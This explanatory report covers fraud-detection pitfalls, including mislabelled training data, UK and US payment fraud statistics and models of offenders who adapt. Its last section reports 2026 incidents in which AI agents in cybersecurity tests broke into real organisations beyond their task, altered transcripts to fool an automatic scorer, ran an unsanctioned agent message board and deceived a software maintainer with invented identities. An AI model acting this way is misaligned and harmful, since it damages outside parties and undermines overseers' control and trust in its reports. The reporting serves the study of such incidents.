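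Astra reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases that it had held back from training. This means a courier labelled as a thief scored higher than one labelled as honest about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But on the real task, Astra deactivated only one courier, who was not one of the 78, and caught none of the thieves.

The simulator's records explain the failure. This is what had happened to the 659 couriers warned in the first half of the year:

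| | Thieves | Not thieves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated by the engine | 199 | 4 | 203 |
| Never deactivated | 254 | 202 | 456 |
| Total | 453 | 206 | 659 |

Nearly all the couriers the engine deactivated were thieves, but it missed 56% of the thieves, and more than half of the couriers it did not deactivate were stealing. Astra's model therefore learned to separate caught thieves from a mixture of honest couriers and missed thieves. The engine had not deactivated any of the 308 couriers in the task, so any thieves among them were of the kind that Astra's labels mostly marked as honest.

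A high AUC can easily coexist with this. Suppose a model ranks caught thieves above honest couriers 93% of the time but ranks missed thieves no better than chance. Caught thieves make up 44% of all thieves, so its AUC against the truth would be

0.44 × 0.93 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.69,

and in a group where all the thieves had escaped the engine it would be 0.5.

The shorter instructions left out the description of the thefts, their costs and the advice about the engine's past decisions. Given the shorter instructions, Astra compared physical evidence about the deliveries with the buildings they were supposed to reach. It deactivated 65 couriers, of whom 40 were among the 78 thieves and 25 were guilty of something the task hadn't asked about. Across 47 combinations of AI model and reasoning effort, the average score rose from 8.8 out of 100 with the longer instructions to 32.0 with the shorter ones.

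Since the longer instructions had recommended the misleading labels, the result doesn't show that Astra would have chosen them by itself. The two versions differ in three ways, and each combination ran only once per version, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels. Tomitsuka and colleagues add that it doesn't show that classifiers are worse than rules. The share of thieves that the engine missed was part of the simulation, not an estimate for any real company.

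Another group of tasks in *Argo-Bench* shows how relying on anomalies instead can go wrong. Some restaurants were colluding with regular customers who claimed refunds for missing items. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that 98 restaurants had paid an unusual share of some refunds, and froze payouts to all of them. Only 26 were fraudulent. The other 72 had careless kitchens and loyal customers, and Opus scored 9.4 out of 100.

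With more reasoning effort, Opus found the same 98 restaurants but then compared how their customers behaved. At the careless ones, a few regulars each claimed on their second and third orders, then kept ordering without further complaints. At the fraudulent ones, a group of regulars claimed on about one order in three all year. Opus froze only those 26 and scored 88.9. The 98 were easier to find than they would be in practice, because the simulator accidentally produced unusual refund shares when it added these cases. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore do not treat the successful runs as evidence that the approach would work on real fraud.

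## Britain's payment fraud after chip cards: offenders move to what is less protected

Offenders can respond to a fraud-detection model by changing what they do, whether the model learns from past frauds or searches for unusual ones. British banks have published their fraud losses by type for more than twenty years. In that time they made one kind of payment after another harder to abuse, and losses moved to payments that were less protected.

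### From copied cards to remote purchases

A card's magnetic stripe gives the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working fake card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a code copied from one payment won't work for another. Britain moved to chip cards in the mid-2000s, and from February 2006 most shoppers had to type in a PIN instead of signing. This protected payments in British shops but not remote purchases, where the customer gives the card details online, by phone or by post.

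APACS, then the banks' payments association, reported that losses on lost and stolen cards fell from about £114 million in 2004 to £54 million in 2008, while remote-purchase fraud rose from about £150 million to £330 million. Counterfeit fraud also rose at first, from about £130 million to £170 million, because British cards still carried a magnetic stripe that criminals could copy and use in countries without chip readers.

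Counterfeit losses have fallen in most years since 2008. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade association that now collects the banks' figures, attributes the fall to chip cards in Britain and their later spread to other countries.

| Losses | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £16.3m | £4.7m | £4.7m |
| Lost and stolen cards | £96.3m | £95.1m | £77.2m | £109.8m |
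| Remote purchases | £432.3m | £506.4m | £412.5m | £423.5m |
| Criminals getting into bank accounts | £137.0m | £152.9m | £199.5m | £104.4m |
| Scams in which the victim authorises the payment | No comparable data | No comparable data | £583.2m | £576.4m |

Remote purchase fraud cost about as much in 2025 as in 2016, but the number of cards affected rose from 1.44 million to 3.20 million, so the average loss per card fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance attributes the fall to one-time passcodes, which banks send to a customer's phone to confirm an online payment. Criminals still trick some customers into revealing the code, but they steal less. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that fraudsters may choose smaller payments to avoid the banks' defences.

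A third possibility is that customers now notice small frauds they used to overlook, perhaps because their phones alert them to every payment. Suppose 1.76 million of the 2025 cases were £20 frauds that nobody would have reported in 2016. They would total only £35 million, and the other 1.44 million cases would average £270. Most of the fall to £132 would then come from customers reporting more small frauds. The sizes of individual frauds would help to tell these explanations apart, but UK Finance doesn't publish them. In the first half of 2026 the number of cases fell by 19% and losses by 10%, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), so the average loss rose by about 11%.

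Growth in online shopping must explain part of the long rise in remote fraud, but it can't easily explain why the number of cases rose by a third in 2024. Across all card payments, fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025 because spending grew faster than fraud. But UK Finance doesn't give this rate for remote purchases alone.

### The American figures

The United States moved to chip cards about ten years after Britain. In October 2015 the card networks began making shops without chip readers pay for counterfeit fraud. The share of in-person spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) compares the two years using a Federal Reserve survey of the card networks.

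| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person card fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn |
| Remote card fraud | $3.40bn | $4.57bn |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | about $15.40 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Remote spending, which includes online shopping, grew by about 11%. If the remote fraud rate had stayed at its 2015 level of $15.40, calculated from the other figures, remote fraud would have risen to about $3.77 billion. Growth in remote spending therefore explains roughly a third of the $1.17 billion increase.

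The other two thirds fit the idea that criminals moved from shops to the internet, though we can't tell from totals whether the same people did so. Card fraud was already growing before the chips arrived. In a separate survey of banks, Gerdes and colleagues found that it rose from $7.99 to $10.80 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, including cash withdrawals. Some of the later rise in remote fraud would therefore probably have happened anyway. But in-person fraud fell by a fifth in the year chip use took off, which is hard to explain without the chips.

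### More fraud, different fraud, and signs that change their meaning

For a fraud model, it matters whether there is more or less fraud, whether the frauds look different, or whether the same features have come to mean something else. The odds that a payment with a certain feature is fraudulent are

odds = (frauds / honest payments) × (share of frauds with the feature / share of honest payments with it).

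Suppose a bank handles a million payments, and 90% of the honest ones come with a correct passcode.

| | Frauds | Frauds with a correct passcode | Fraud rate with passcode | Fraud rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 5% | 0.006% | 0.94% |
| Fraud doubles but looks the same | 2,000 | 5% | 0.011% | 1.87% |
| Criminals trick customers out of passcodes | 1,000 | 60% | 0.067% | 0.40% |

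If fraud doubles but looks the same, the model still ranks payments in the right order, and the bank only has to raise its estimated probabilities and perhaps move its threshold. If instead the number of frauds stays the same but criminals learn to obtain passcodes, a correct passcode becomes much weaker evidence that a payment is honest. A payment without a passcode used to be about 170 times as likely to be fraudulent as a payment with one, and now it is six times as likely. The old model will give passcodes too much weight until the bank retrains it on frauds committed with correct passcodes.

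A feature's meaning can also change even if criminals do nothing new. If many honest customers buy new phones or start shopping online, an unfamiliar device becomes a weaker sign of fraud, and a model trained on earlier data will raise more false alarms.

A drop in a model's performance doesn't show which of these changes has occurred, or whether any has. Manapat attributed most of the decline in Stripe's second model to missing labels rather than new methods of fraud.

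### Finding a threshold with small payments

Suppose a bank approves online payments of up to £250 from an unfamiliar device and asks for a passcode above that. An offender who has bought the details of several of the bank's cards doesn't know the rule, so he starts small. Payments of £10, £20, £40, £80 and £160 go through, but the bank asks for a passcode at £320. He then tries £240, which goes through, and £280 and £260, which don't. After nine attempts he knows the limit is between £240 and £260, and from then on he spends £240 at a time.

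Suppose that each month the bank used to see 20,000 honest payments and 20 frauds of £200 to £250 from unfamiliar devices. Such a payment had a 0.1% chance of being fraudulent. If offenders move another 300 frauds a month into this group, the chance rises to 1.6%, but a model trained on the earlier payments still treats payments like these as safe.

Complaints from cardholders eventually give the bank the labels it needs, and it lowers the limit to £150. The offender can repeat his tests in an afternoon because he learns the result of each payment within seconds. The bank may wait weeks for a label, so he can adapt much faster.

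The bank could make testing harder by setting a random limit for each card, say between £150 and £350. The offender would then get inconsistent results and learn only how often a given amount goes through. The bank could also look for one device trying rising amounts on several cards. Both measures would make the system more complicated, and with a random limit the bank would sometimes ask honest customers for a passcode at £160.

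Real models use many features besides the amount. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an offender who can submit test cases and see only whether the filter accepts them. They proved that if the filter adds up points for each feature, he can find a disguise close to the smallest change that would get him past it, and the number of tests he needs grows only moderately with the number of features.

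### Models of an offender who responds

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated fraud and spam detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary, assuming that each knows everything relevant about the other. The adversary knows how the classifier scores a case and what each change to the case would cost. He makes the lowest-cost change that gets the case through, provided the gain exceeds the cost.

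Suppose a fraudulent order scores 70 and the bank blocks everything above 50. The unfamiliar device adds 15 points, the mismatched address 12 and the high amount 10. Hiding the device would cost the offender £60, arranging a matching address £40 and reducing the order £30. To avoid the block, he has to remove at least 20 points. The cheapest way is to change the address and the amount, which removes 22 points for £70. If the fraud is worth £200 to him, he makes both changes and the order goes through with a score of 48.

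A bank that knows these costs can work out the same answer. For each payment that scores 48, it then estimates the probability that the payment is a disguised fraud that would otherwise have scored 70, and adds this to the probability that it was an ordinary fraud from the start. Dalvi and colleagues tested such a classifier on spam, and it did much better than one that ignored the adversary. Their main analysis covers only one move by each side, so it doesn't show where repeated retraining would end.

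In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues assume that the firm moves first. It publishes its rule, everyone affected knows the rule exactly, and each person changes their features if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. The firm knows how much effort and expense each change takes and chooses its rule with the response in mind. Suppose any offender would find it worthwhile to lower his score by up to 15 points. A bank that wants to stop payments with a true score above 50 can then set its threshold at 35. An offender with a true score of 60 can lower it only to 45, so his payments stay blocked. The bank doesn't have to keep adjusting its threshold, because it has already allowed for the response. But honest customers with scores between 35 and 50 must now also change their behaviour or have their payments blocked.

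Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, made no assumption about what any offender knows. They described only how the data as a whole change when a firm uses a given model, and asked what happens if the firm keeps retraining on the latest data. For suitably well-behaved measures of error, they proved that retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model:

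ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond, γ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β how sensitive the slope of that error is to changes in the model and the data.

Suppose a bank divides its checks between shop and online payments, and each month sets the online share of checks equal to the previous month's online share of fraud, so that γ and β are both 1. Suppose also that for every 10 percentage points of checks the bank moves online, 8 points of fraud move to shops. If the bank starts with 20% of its checks online, the online share of fraud in the following months is 74%, 31%, 65%, 38% and 60%, and it eventually settles at 50%. If 12 points of fraud move instead, and the bank starts with 40% of its checks online, the online share of fraud is 62%, 36%, 67%, 29% and 75%. These swings keep growing until, each month, nearly all the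 fraud is on one side and nearly all the checks are on the other.

Retraining can settle on a model that isn't good for the bank. At 50%, the bank correctly predicts where fraud will occur, but there could still be a lot of it. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish such a stable model from the best one, which takes into account how the data change in response to the model. They prove that the two are close when that response is weak.

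In all three models, the firm eventually learns the true labels. If it instead counts missed frauds as honest, retraining can produce a fraud detector that predicts recorded fraud perfectly but still misses the rest. The three models also cover only changes in the cases that the detector scores, whereas a fraudster can move to another bank or to a kind of payment that the detector does not score.

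### Why authorised scams look normal

In an authorised scam, the victim makes the payment. UK Finance has comparable figures for these scams only from 2020. Since then, the mix of losses has changed more than the total, which rose from £421 million in 2020 to a peak of £583 million in 2021, fell to £460 million by 2023 and was back up to £576 million in 2025.

| Authorised scams | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
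| The victim means to pay someone genuine, but the money goes to a criminal | £284m | £139m |
| The victim pays the intended person, who is dishonest | £299m | £437m |

Someone buying a house may get an email, apparently from their solicitor, with new account details. Banks now compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, which can expose this trick. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the check started at the largest firms in 2019 and later covered about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the system for most instant bank transfers in Britain. But a fake investment firm passes the check if its account is in the name it gave the victim. UK Finance points out that customers who trust the payee also tend to ignore warnings.

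This looks like displacement, since losses fell where the new check works and rose where it doesn't. But UK Finance credits public warnings for the decline in calls from fake bank staff and police officers. Investment scams can also take years to come to light, so part of the 2025 total belongs to earlier years. And different criminals may have committed the two kinds of scam.

A model trained on stolen-card fraud flags unfamiliar devices, odd addresses and failed identity checks. A scam payment has none of these signs because the real customer makes it. It can look safer than an ordinary payment if the customer confirms it with a passcode and clicks through a warning.

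Scammers also build up a payment history that looks harmless. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments of about £640 each, and the first ones are usually small. If a victim sends £50, then £100, £200 and £400, each payment is only twice the last, and after the first one the payee is no longer new. A model trained before the victim realises it is a scam learns to treat rising payments to a recent payee as normal. Once the victim reports it, the bank has to relabel the whole series.

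Victims decide whether to report a scam, and some may be too ashamed to, as Dhama suggests. They also have less reason to report it if they expect no refund, and before October 2024 refunds depended on the bank. Frontier Economics report that in 2023, banks that had signed a voluntary code repaid 68% of their customers' losses, while banks outside it repaid 17%, excluding one that had its own refund guarantee. The banks that repaid least may therefore also have had the most incomplete fraud labels.

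### What the refund rule did

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay up to £85,000 to most victims who were tricked into authorising a payment. The victim's firm and the firm that received the money each pay half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and refuse customers who were careless. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money to another British account. Victims have to claim within 13 months.

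The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate it. In the first year, the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower than the average for 2023, and the number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. However, UK Finance reported that losses from authorised scams rose by 19% in 2025 and cases by 7%.

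The two sources disagree partly because they date scams differently. Frontier Economics counted each scam in the month it happened, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim, so an investment scam from early 2024 might appear in UK Finance's total for 2025. Investment scams account for about two thirds of the 2025 rise. But losses from all other scams also rose, from £326 million in 2024 to £355 million in 2025, slightly above the £352 million lost in 2023. Late investment claims can therefore explain only part of the rise, and other differences in timing and coverage would have to explain the 21% fall since 2023.

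Counting scams by the date they happened can understate recent losses, because some victims report late. Frontier Economics collected the data in December 2025, at least two years after the 2023 scams but only about three months after those of September 2025. If a tenth of the value of the newer scams was still unreported and the 2023 figures were complete, the real fall would be 12%. Frontier Economics acknowledge the delay and draw no conclusion about long-running scams.

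They also had no control group, because the rule applied to every firm at once. Their main evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand improved the most, and that firms said it had prompted them to invest. But firms with unusually bad figures one year tend to improve the next anyway, and a law that let banks hold suspicious payments for longer came into force in the same month as the rule. The rule probably helped reduce fraud, since it made receiving firms pay for scams that had previously cost most of them little, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

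Newer figures are less encouraging, with losses from authorised scams up another 22% and cases up 25% in the first half of 2026, according to The Paypers. Older scams reported late are a poor explanation for this rise, because losses from purchase scams rose by 24%, and people who order something online usually notice within weeks that it hasn't arrived.

The published totals can also change long after the event. UK Finance first reported that authorised scam cases fell by 20% in 2024. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) repeated that figure and the industry's explanation, which was better detection and more aware customers. In the 2026 report, the number of cases in 2024 is only 0.4% below the number in 2023. The figure for 2024 losses was also revised, from the £450.7 million given in Credit Connect's *Over £1.17bn lost to fraud in 2024* to £484.0 million,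 which turned a 2% fall into a 5% rise. UK Finance says it revises its figures after corrections or new information, but gives no reason for this revision.

### More scams or more reports

The number of claims is the number of scams multiplied by the share that victims report. A refund gives victims a reason to report, so the rule could have raised the number of claims even if the number of scams stayed the same. If victims used to report 25% of scams, an increase to 26.75% would produce the whole 7% rise in cases in 2025.

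Claims fell by about 15% in the rule's first year, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). PSR's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* treats the lower number of claims as proof that firms were stopping fraud. That follows only if victims were still at least about as likely to report scams. If the share of scams reported rose from 50% to 55%, scams fell by 23%, but if it dropped to 45%, they fell by only 6%. Reporting seems more likely to have risen, since refunds became more generous, in which case the 15% understates the fall in scams.

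Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour affected reported scams. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, which would limit its effect on reporting. But victims may hear about it from friends or the bank's website when they look for help, so the 24% figure is only a rough guide to how many victims know.

A survey can count scams that victims never reported to a bank. In PSR (2025), more than a third of British adults said scammers had targeted them. The survey can't show whether scams became rarer, because it covered experiences since November 2024, while the previous one covered 2019 to 2024. Asking the same question about the same length of time each year would make the results comparable, though any survey would still miss people who don't realise they were cheated.

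Banks could better estimate the share of victims who report fraud by examining the accounts that criminals use to collect the money. When a bank closes such an account, it can identify everyone who paid into it. If 40 people paid in, 35 of them were victims, and 14 of those victims had complained, the share reported was 40%. Repeating this for accounts closed before and after October 2024 would show whether reporting had changed. The estimate would be too high if banks mostly find these accounts through complaints, since accounts that nobody complained about would rarely enter the sample.

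Refunds can lead to wrong labels as well as missing ones. A customer may claim that a genuine payment was a scam, or that a disappointing purchase was a fraud. The published claim figures don't show how often this happens. PSR (2026) reports that only 3% of claims failed because the customer had not taken enough care, but this doesn't measure how many claims were dishonest.

About three in ten claims fall outside the rule. Which? (2026) points to sharp growth in scam payments between accounts at the same bank and in those sent abroad, neither of which the rule covers. UK Finance's figures show losses from international payments rising from £25.9 million in 2023 to £49.9 million in 2024 and £69.6 million in 2025. Scammers have no direct reason to care whether victims are refunded, but they would have a reason to avoid British transfers if banks now checked those more strictly. The timing only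 partly fits this explanation, because losses almost doubled in 2024, when the rule was in force for less than three months. Banks had known since 2023 that the rule was coming and may have tightened their checks early, but the growth could equally have begun for reasons unconnected with the rule.

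## How cases of AI misbehaviour came to light in 2026

AI developers learn about misbehaviour from the cases somebody notices, just as banks and insurers learn about fraud. Many AI cases involve agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, an agent told to fix a program so that it passes its tests might delete the tests instead. A misaligned system is scheming if it hides its aims from its overseers, as an agent would if it left the tests alone only while it believed someone was watching.

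In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems. The best-documented attacks happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers measure an agent's abilities by switching off some safeguards and telling it to break into a target. Such an attack becomes a public case of AI misbehaviour only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI model and discloses it.

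### Two companies investigating the same attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents were OpenAI's. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials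 after the break-in. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face through an alert set off by a separate intrusion into its own systems. It also had help from a victim that had noticed the attack and published what it knew.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board that agents had set up without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The incident managers did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered.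 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

The June alert resembles an insurance claim that an investigator opens and then clears. The monitoring worked, but the people who read the alert misjudged it.

### Searching old test records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July. By the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The incidents spanned six runs, and in four of them Claude attacked the same company.

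In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, knew this at the time.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would probably not have revealed those attacks. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package in a public library. The library's security system recognised the package as malicious and removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own review.

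Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. In September Anthropic explained that the review had left out a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* calls the first review company-wide, but it covered only cybersecurity tests in which staff believed Claude could have reached the internet.

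Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). A first scan picked out the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four is weak evidence that the search misses few cases, since a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts, so the search provides little evidence about misbehaviour that leaves no sign of internet access.

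| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Staff were gathering records for METR |
| Three other Claude models | From April | 24 July | Review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Internal alert, then a comparison of credentials with the victim |

The delays ranged from about a week to about seven months. They resemble the verification latency of card fraud, except that a complaint might never have come.

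Two other cases took months to become public. One involved an OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. The other involved intrusions by Google's Gemini in May, which were confirmed only in September. These dates don't show who first noticed either case, or how.

One disclosure can influence which cases come to light next. Because OpenAI's agents had reached the internet, Anthropic's staff looked for signs that Claude had done the same. If a different incident had prompted the review, they might have searched the same records for something else.

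### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found misbehaviour in its own tests too. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July but went unnoticed until the alert.

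Staff then reviewed all 122 runs with automatic scans and expert analysis. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. The first check after the alert had found one of these runs, and staff found the other nine only because they reviewed the rest.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

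| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

A list of ten incidents doesn't show whether they came from 122 runs or 122,000. Knowing how many runs each model made turns the counts into shares that can be compared. Without those numbers, readers couldn't tell whether Mythos 5 appeared on the list so often only because AISI had tested it more. Anthropic also gave a total in July, and its six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500. But it didn't break the total down by model, so its figures don't allow the same comparison.

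The comparison has limits even within AISI's test. If the five other models each misbehaved in 6% of runs, there would still be about a 1 in 15 chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The usual margin of error around 8%, roughly 4.5% to 14%, is too narrow because it assumes independent runs.

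### Why 8% is not a rate for ordinary use

AISI gave the agents a hard task and, to measure the most the models could do, gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended scope. This explains only some of the behaviour, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

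Other tests show how much the conditions matter. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with 21% in AISI's test. Two newer Claude models took such actions in about 30% of runs of Anthropic's exercise, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

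OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions that surround it in ChatGPT. The same reduction may not hold for AISI's 8% result, which came from a different test. Most ordinary users also don't ask an agent to attack anything, so estimating a rate for ordinary use would require a random sample of that use.

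The share of agents involved can also vary greatly within one incident, depending on which agents are counted. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If there were 20,000 agents, 3.5% took part. But among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% did.

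### From operational failure to misalignment

In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Claude had been told it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it repeatedly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfigured tests.

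In September Anthropic reclassified the incidents as misalignment. It identified biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

The new classification rested partly on experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after changing the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Staff also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

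The experiments also weakened Anthropic's cautious hope that more advanced models behave better. That hope came from its newest model, an internal research model, which the company said in July had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real. When staff reran the model from points in that transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the faulty test explains more of the behaviour. The model recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considers the model's behaviour reckless because it almost never questioned its assumption.

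Anthropic considers Claude's behaviour misaligned even though the tests were misconfigured, and it believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet. It is using "misaligned" broadly, since Claude was pursuing the goal that the test had set and the developers objected to what it was willing to do to reach it. Fewer of the 2026 incidents would count under a narrower definition that covers only unintended final goals.

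Automatic reviewers can repeat the mistake Anthropic made in July. When Anthropic tried its new monitors for sabotage and reckless behaviour on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. METR also relied on an automatic reviewer, using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts because it had far too much material to read. However, about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. The analysis failed to make clear that one agent was being deceptive when it gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying but couldn't rule it out.

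### What investigators concluded about motive

Harmful acts are also not always evidence of hidden aims. Each of these tests told an agent to break into something, so an agent could do real damage just by misjudging where the exercise ended.

Anthropic found no sign that Claude had pursued goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Analyses of the model's internal activity also weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than its statements implied. These results don't establish scheming, but they are reasons not to take Mythos 5's statements at face value.

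METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, so mistaken beliefs don't explain it. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, and none did so. The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying there was "no malicious intent", but he was talking about OpenAI, not its models.

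OpenAI classifies the agents' conduct as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as intended, and says they were looking for solutions to copy. Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July. METR put more weight on the agents' interest in learning about the program that would score them. It classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

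Both motives amount to cheating, but the agents' interest in the scorer helps explain why they tampered with their own records. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to make a false success appear genuine, wrongly believing that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. At least 96 of the transcripts that METR examined contained altered entries, though all the alterations it found were small trials.

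METR found that the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always directed at the automatic scorer, not at people. The agents also discussed their plans openly in written reasoning that OpenAI could read, and signs of hiding anything from people were rare and weak. The tampering looks like scheming, but whether it counts depends partly on whether an automatic scorer is an overseer. The scorer arguably was one, since it was one of OpenAI's checks, but tampering aimed at a scorer is different from hiding an aim from OpenAI's staff.

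Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat. Their task instructions didn't ask for this, but other agents did, and sometimes pressured those that hesitated. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they helped, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

The clearest deception of people occurred in AISI's runs. An agent invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* referred to "a heap of deception", while AISI used the more cautious phrase "potentially deceptive". AISI concluded that the deception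 was a by-product of pursuing the task, and it can't yet say when the agent understood that the people were real. The agent deceived outsiders, not the AISI staff overseeing it.

These conclusions may change. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation should also establish whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances and whether its training had reinforced the misbehaviour. That could take weeks or months, and METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover either question. METR has since agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents for an initial eight weeks.

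## What caught AI cases show about misalignment that is harder to catch

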